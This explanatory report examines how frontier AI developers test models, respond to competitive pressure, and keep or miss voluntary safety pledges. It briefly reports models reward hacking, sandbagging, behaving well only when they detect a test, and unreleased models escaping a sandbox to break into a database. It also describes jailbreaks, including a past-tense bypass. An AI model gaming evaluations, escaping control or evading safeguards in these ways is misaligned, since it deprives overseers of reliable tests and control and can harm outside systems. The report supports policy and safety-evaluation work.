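# How AI developers fund safety research, test models before release and resist pressure to deploy

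## What AI developers are asked to do and why competition works against it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its lab Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with them and publish many of their models with open weights. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it.

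Governments, researchers and the companies' own employees ask frontier developers to fund safety research, to test a model before anyone relies on it, and to hold it back if the tests go badly, even if a rival ships first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gave an early and fairly demanding version of these requests. It describes a responsible developer as one that tests its systems during development, studies their social effects before release, and is willing to abandon a project that does not meet a high safety standard or to delay a release until it has established that the system poses no risk to the public.

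Much of this still depends on companies' promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a danger level. As of February 2026, only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

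### A model's path to release, and where a company can stop

Development starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate. A company can decline to start the run, or it can leave material out of the training data, such as virology papers that might help somebody build a weapon, although filters make mistakes and cost money at this scale. Company rules have not always covered the decision to train. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved releases of their most capable models, but OpenAI explained in October 2023 that the board dealt with deployment decisions and not with whether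 to train a model.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many of the tasks involve running code and using tools, so a model can do damage at this stage, before anyone has finished testing it. It can also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developer didn't intend. The company can pause the run, fix the problem and resume from a saved copy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* described guidelines that OpenAI issued for this stage in September 2026. They include a monitor that can pause a run automatically, and thresholds that block progress when a model too often recognises that it is in a test.

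Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff, before or instead of public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places it between research and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Outsiders see little of this stage, but it can still harm them. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, unreleased versions of OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Staff sometimes work with variants that lack the usual refusals. Models also now write much of the code behind their successors (over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, by the company's own figure from June 2026), so a flaw or an act of sabotage at this stage could carry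 over into the next model.

External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public, in full or to selected users. Many company rules take effect at this point. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Safeguards include refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. After release, a company can still narrow access to or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model.

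Stopping work on a model gets harder as its release approaches. Before pre-training, a company has spent little on the model but also has little evidence that anything is wrong. Just before release, it has the best evidence it will get before the public uses the model, but it has already spent the money, customers are waiting and a rival may be launching the same week.

### Four kinds of test and what they miss

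A dangerous capability test measures what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. For example, evaluators might check whether it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a biological weapon, which can involve directly asking the model for dangerous information.

An alignment test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend and accepts human oversight. For example, an evaluator might give a model a programming task and a flawed grader that would award full marks for no work, then check whether the model exploits the flaw.

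Safeguard tests check whether people can get around a model's protections. Bengio and colleagues cite one case in which researchers bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Red-teaming overlaps with all of these. A red team plays the attacker and keeps trying different ways to reach a goal, without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment and reach the live internet.

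All of these tests can prove that an attack exists, but they can't prove that none does, even after a thousand failed attempts. Askell and colleagues noted that nobody can test every possible input to a neural network. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the model could therefore still fail once in every 1,000 uses. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day would produce 10,000 failures daily.

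That calculation is generous because it assumes that the trials resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other experiments, models underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. Models also now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass all 3,000 trials. Low capability scores also soon become outdated, because users find better prompts, attach tools or give the model more computing time per answer.

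A developer therefore often has to decide whether to release a model without knowing whether it is safe. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether that was careful or reckless depends a good deal on who has the burden of proof. If a company may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, weak tests favour release. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, who must argue in writing, with evidence, that a particular training run or use of a model is acceptably safe. In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

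### The race argument

Safety work takes time and computing power. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that tighter security in its research environments had caused significant costs and delays, and that its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A company with no competitors could do this work and finish later.

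*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

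Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and all of them have settled on the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a sliver ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The price is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss balance:

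*s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

Surprisingly, the risk at the same settings rises from a half to two thirds if the two teams know their own capabilities, or both teams'. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader needs to move only fast enough to stay in front, so it can be cautious when its lead is wide but not when its rival is close. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every launch, which puts them closer to this case than to the one in which teams don't know even their own capabilities.

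The model is very simple, with one finish line, a winner who takes everything, and no way for caution to help a team go faster. Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion even when being first is only moderately valuable and the race can go on indefinitely. Companies in most industries invest in safety because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues find all of these incentives weaker in AI. Customers cannot inspect a model, its own developer can barely measure the risk, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. They argue that drug companies, which also race to market, do not race to the bottom on safety because they already pay for more of the harm their failures cause. Competition can still undermine safety in mature industries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI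 Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

### The argument in numbers

A simple game with invented figures illustrates the incentives. Two firms each choose whether to test fully or rush. If both test, each earns 70. If only one rushes, it earns 100 and the other earns 40. If both rush, each earns 70 because neither gets ahead. Rushing also carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs society 1,000, including 50 that the firm pays. The expected accident loss from rushing is therefore 5 for the firm and 100 for society.

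| The firm's choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 70 | 40 |
| Rush, paying 50 of the damage | 100 − 5 = 95 | 70 − 5 = 65 |
| Rush, paying all 1,000 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 70 − 100 = −30 |

If a firm pays only its 50 of the loss, it earns more by rushing whatever its rival does. It earns 95 instead of 70 if the rival tests, and 65 instead of 40 if the rival rushes. Both firms follow the same reasoning and end up with 65 each, when they could have had 70 each by testing. If a firm that rushes bears the whole loss, testing earns more, with 70 instead of 0 if the rival tests and 40 instead of −30 if the rival rushes.

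Rushing earns the firm an extra 30 whatever its rival does, so testing becomes the better choice once the firm's expected accident cost exceeds 30. With a 10% chance of an accident, that happens when the firm bears more than 300 of the 1,000 cost. Raising the chance of an accident has much less effect. If the firm still bears only 50 of the cost, rushing remains the better choice until that chance passes 60%.

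Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help competitors cooperate: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, small losses for a firm that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. The game falls short on most of them. A firm that tests instead of rushing gives up 25, whether its rival tests or rushes. An agreement between the two firms would earn each of them only 5. Outsiders face an expected loss of 190 when both firms rush, so they have far more at stake in the agreement than the firms that would have to make it.

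*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people cut corners in a race. In each round, paired players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move paid more immediately but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people played unsafe, and their general appetite for risk did not predict it either. However, players were much more likely to play unsafe when their rival had just done so, and those who had fallen behind also leaned towards unsafe moves. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses in advance, and the effect of falling behind was statistically fragile. The players were also individuals in a game, without boards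 or investors. Still, the result fits the race argument better than the idea that corner-cutting comes from unusually reckless people.

People inside the companies describe their position in much the same way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It argues that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard game theory term for this situation in its headline. The signatories are in a position to know about the pressure, but believing in it is also convenient for company leaders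 because it excuses each of them from slowing down first.

Competition between countries may have worse effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China would take time and money away from safety research, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it, and promote secrecy that stifles public debate about the risks.

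### When care pays, and what delay costs

The race argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues conceded that it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and enter a market whose rules are clearer. Some of the business research that Askell and colleagues cite finds that these benefits often outweigh the leader's. They presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, which is also how they explained treating companies as pure profit-seekers, an assumption they did not find plausible.

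Another reply is that the market can reward care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. In the game above, a firm that tests would need to gain more than 25 from such goodwill for testing to be the better choice.

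The mechanism is plausible, and the threat of losing staff is real enough. Fortune (2026) reported that employees were breaking ranks and asking former colleagues whether they still wanted to work on technology that could cause a catastrophe. But the evidence that the mechanism is strong comes mostly from Amodei's own recollection, and he runs the company that benefits from the story. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that the race to the top works best for the leading company, whose progress speeds up its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf's larger objection is that voluntary oversight, without a government to enforce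 it, lasts only as long as it suits the company.

Reputation also works only on what people can see. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this in a race model by giving unsafe developers some chance of being found out, in which case nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing. With the same rule added to the two-firm game and everything else held fixed, rushing stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 25% if the rival tests, or about 36% if the rival is also rushing. Reputation is therefore a weaker deterrent when the rival is already rushing, and customers who cannot judge a model's safety themselves will seldom expose a developer that rushes.

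The last objection is that delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues that not building AI would either deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The two-firm game leaves out what users lose by waiting. The expected damage when both firms rush is 200, so rushing would be better for society only if users lost more than that by waiting. For real models, nobody knows either the expected damage from rushing or the loss from waiting.

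The worry about rivals is harder to quantify. When only one firm tests, it still removes one of the two chances of an accident, so society gains 100 and the firm loses 25. But society gains that much only if the damage does not depend on who leads. If the careful firm's restraint lets someone who will use the lead badly take it, some of the benefit disappears. American companies and officials make this argument about China.

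A delay also helps only if researchers can use the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act in the world to any significant degree, which left researchers little to study. He thinks current models show plenty of what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

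## Voluntary pledges from 2023 to 2026 and how well companies kept them

In the two-firm game, a promise to test has no effect unless the firm loses something by breaking it. Frontier developers have made three joint safety pledges to governments: one to the Biden White House in July 2023, one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and one to the Trump White House in September 2026. None of them carries a penalty. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment, and only if somebody notices, so the pledges' effect depends heavily on their exact wording and on how much outsiders can check.

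### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to make the 2023 pledge. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research societal risks, and use AI to help address problems such as climate change and cancer.

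In July 2023 the pledge covered only future models superior to any then available, as the Center for AI Safety explained in *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, which brought in companies behind the frontier. For every significant new public release within that scope, a company would publish a report that included its safety evaluations. The pledge didn't set a deadline for the report or define what counts as a release.

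The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul, go further. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, a commitment missing from the 2023 pledge. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. It may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

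Setting a deadline seems to have helped, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework or a draft in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened.

The third pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to machines that outthink people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 pledge, are missing. The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control:

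1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
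4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that there is no common auditor or agreed way of testing, which leaves each company to choose its own. The four layers don't require companies to publish what the auditor finds or to hold back a model that the auditor thinks is dangerous. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted a stronger commitment in Seoul on holding back dangerous models.

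The Accord is still a change of direction for this administration. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. For the companies, though, the four commitments add little to what frontier developers had already promised, the Center for AI Safety judged in its newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It thought the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards might matter more. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to hold back the quality and pace of their products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver. The Accord might work as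 one in practice, but no court has ruled on that.

The signatories first set dates on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force. Under the schedule reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The schedule sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

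### Two attempts to measure compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments in the 2023 pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

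The companies met an average of 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had had more than 15 months to act.

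All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only those two ran red-teaming that covered every kind of risk in the pledge. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them showed nothing at all, and none met more than two of the three indicators. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because five companies with at most two thirds each cannot lift the average of 16 above 21%.)

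A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the scores do not show that companies broke half of their promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose the details. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge.

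The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures safety practices more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to whistleblower protection, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The last column of the table shows the results for the 2023 pledge.

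| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | 2023 pledge indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B− | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 67% |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D | did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D | did not sign |
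| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | did not sign |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators but got a C. A company can keep most of the 2023 pledge and still fall well short of what these experts want, partly because the pledge required so little.

The index also reports that Z.ai, which promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, had not done so more than a year later. The reviewers told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework too. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment to stop when a risk is intolerable.

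There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact grades. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, not every reviewer graded every area, and the individual grades are confidential. The institute had to assume that companies' official statements are true. It is also a campaigning organisation, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. With equal weights, though, these two could change an overall score by only about 0.14 points, far less than Anthropic's two-point lead over xAI.

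Both scorecards rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks much like one that doesn't test. Individual releases better show what companies do when a launch date arrives and the paperwork isn't ready.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and what counts as a release

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free for anyone to use within days. It did not publish a system card, the report that describes a model's tests and their results, until 16 April. Critics said the first version lacked detail.

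Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already done safety tests and red-teaming. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was honouring them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

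Google's three-week delay in publishing test results broke no written deadline, because neither the 2023 pledge nor the Seoul text sets one. But the 2023 pledge covers significant public releases, and it is hard to see why a leading model that anyone can use for free wouldn't count. Calling the model experimental doesn't change the answers it gives to someone who wants help with a weapon.

The explanation is also awkward for Google even if it is true. Either the company had its test results by 25 March and could have published at least a summary that day, or it released the model to the public before it had finished checking it. Writing a good card takes time, but Google could have set a later launch date.

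### Grok 4 and a framework that came late

xAI did not make the 2023 pledge, but it did sign in Seoul. The framework it produced for the Paris deadline was a draft, and it applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI said it would finish the document within three months and missed that date. It then launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with neither a final framework nor a system card. The day before, the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, had praised Hitler.

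Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI was similarly critical. Both worked for competitors, so xAI's supporters could discount their criticism. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He didn't give the results, and the critics' complaint was more or less that xAI hadn't disclosed them.

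xAI published the final framework and a system card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. According to the card, Grok 4 beat human experts on some tests of practical biology knowledge, and xAI had installed filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. This is just the sort of thing outsiders would have wanted to know in July.

The framework also shows that a company can technically keep a pledge by setting itself a very lenient limit. One of xAI's limits concerns MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. xAI set the maximum acceptable rate at 50%, and Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%.

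xAI has since published cards for several later models, including Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and by 2026 it had a fuller framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not impressed. They found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, no data on whether the models can carry out AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also skipped the institute's survey for the first time, and its overall grade fell from D to F. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has promised under the Accord to form an internal safety team by the end of December 2026.

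### DeepSeek, Kimi and models that nobody can recall

DeepSeek signed none of the three pledges. In December 2024, however, it and 16 other Chinese companies accepted domestic safety commitments that include red-teaming, according to a January 2025 account by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights. Its technical report presented the model as about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 and contained no safety test results.

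DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 privately. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute found no published safety framework. Binding national rules shape what Chinese developers disclose, so DeepSeek's silence may be weaker evidence about its safety work than an American company's would be. DeepSeek came closest to answering in a paper on its earlier model R1, which its researchers published in *Nature* in September 2025. They rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, similar to that of an older OpenAI model, and much better with DeepSeek's "risk control system".

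That system is a separate layer of checks around the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, along with most of the protections that developers of hosted models rely on. OpenAI or Google can partly make up for weak testing by monitoring how people use a model, blocking accounts and adding filters when a new jailbreak appears. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, and users can remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of further training. Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests is therefore of little use. The developer needs to test what the model can do without its refusals before publishing the weights, because it can't act on the results afterwards.

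Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model, although their results arrive after its release. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The US government regards China as a rival in AI, but anyone with enough hardware can download the same model and repeat the experiment.

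Another Chinese company, Moonshot, dealt with this problem earlier in the process, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing training data has an advantage over refusals because users can't unlock a skill the model never learned. Somebody would have to teach it to the model, which takes data, expertise and computing power. Moonshot also waited until 4 November to publish the weights, which gave it 12 days to reconsider.

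The gain in safety was fairly small. The filtered model is still far better at hacking than Kimi's predecessor, which scored 33% on the same test. Much of that improvement probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it wants programmers to use. The filtering also seems to have done little commercial harm. Sebastian Raschka reported that in early December the model led the open-weight field on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

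Moonshot had not signed any of the three pledges either, but it took a measure that none of them requires and disclosed that the measure had only partly worked. Google and xAI, which had signed pledges, published their test results late.

### Whether companies can police themselves

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies understand their own models better than any official does, and that tests go out of date too quickly for legislators to keep up. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar case in July 2026, calling for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The Financial Industry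 Regulatory Authority is much stronger than anything AI companies have signed so far. It is a private body, but American brokers have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it.

Pledges are also quick. The Accord's signatories agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing, and the first deadlines fall within about three months of signing. By contrast, the Trump administration struggled to issue even a voluntary testing scheme. It planned to sign an executive order in May 2026 but cancelled the signing because Trump feared the order would slow American companies down against China. The version Trump signed in June invites companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*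 (2026). Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow the same practices in several countries.

The same researchers give the main reasons for doubt. A company can sign and then do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way nobody can verify, while the public assumes somebody has dealt with the problem. The 2023 pledge included no way to check for any of this. Competition makes it worse, because a company that keeps its promise while a rival breaks the same one loses just as much as if neither had signed.

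Public pressure had some effect. Google published its model card after three weeks of criticism, and xAI published its model card and framework after six. But both companies responded only after the public had their models, which would have been too late if the models had been open-weight.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage has happened. Sacks's argument is weaker for very large disasters, because the harm could cost more than any company owns.

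Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the Accord's outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Wang and colleagues had made a milder recommendation, that six months after making a pledge, companies publish a report on what they have done to fulfil each part of it. The Accord includes neither idea. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, so the public may never hear about it if an auditor finds serious faults at one of the six companies next year.

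## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power and what companies spend on safety research now

The three joint pledges covered what companies would test and report, but not how much they would spend. On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the first of them, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, usually called compute, to research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Compute is often the scarcest resource in an AI company. An experiment on a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips, and while a safety team is using them, they can't train the next model or serve customers.

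### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Developers align models largely by having people judge the models' answers, which stops working once a model does things that people can't judge. The team had a four-year plan to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of compute to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help grade this automated researcher during training. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. To check the whole process, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them.

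For this, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fix the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it added later. The South China Morning Post left those words out of its report, making the promise sound as if it might grow with the company. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem, not specifically to the team. It called the team its chief bet but expected many others to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%.

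OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it had secured, whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

The team lasted less than eleven months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned a few days later, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

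OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team had no way to make these executives keep the company's public promise.

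Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

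Kahn's sources were anonymous, which normally calls for some caution, but they had a good reason to withhold their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Leike made much the same complaint as Kahn's sources under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

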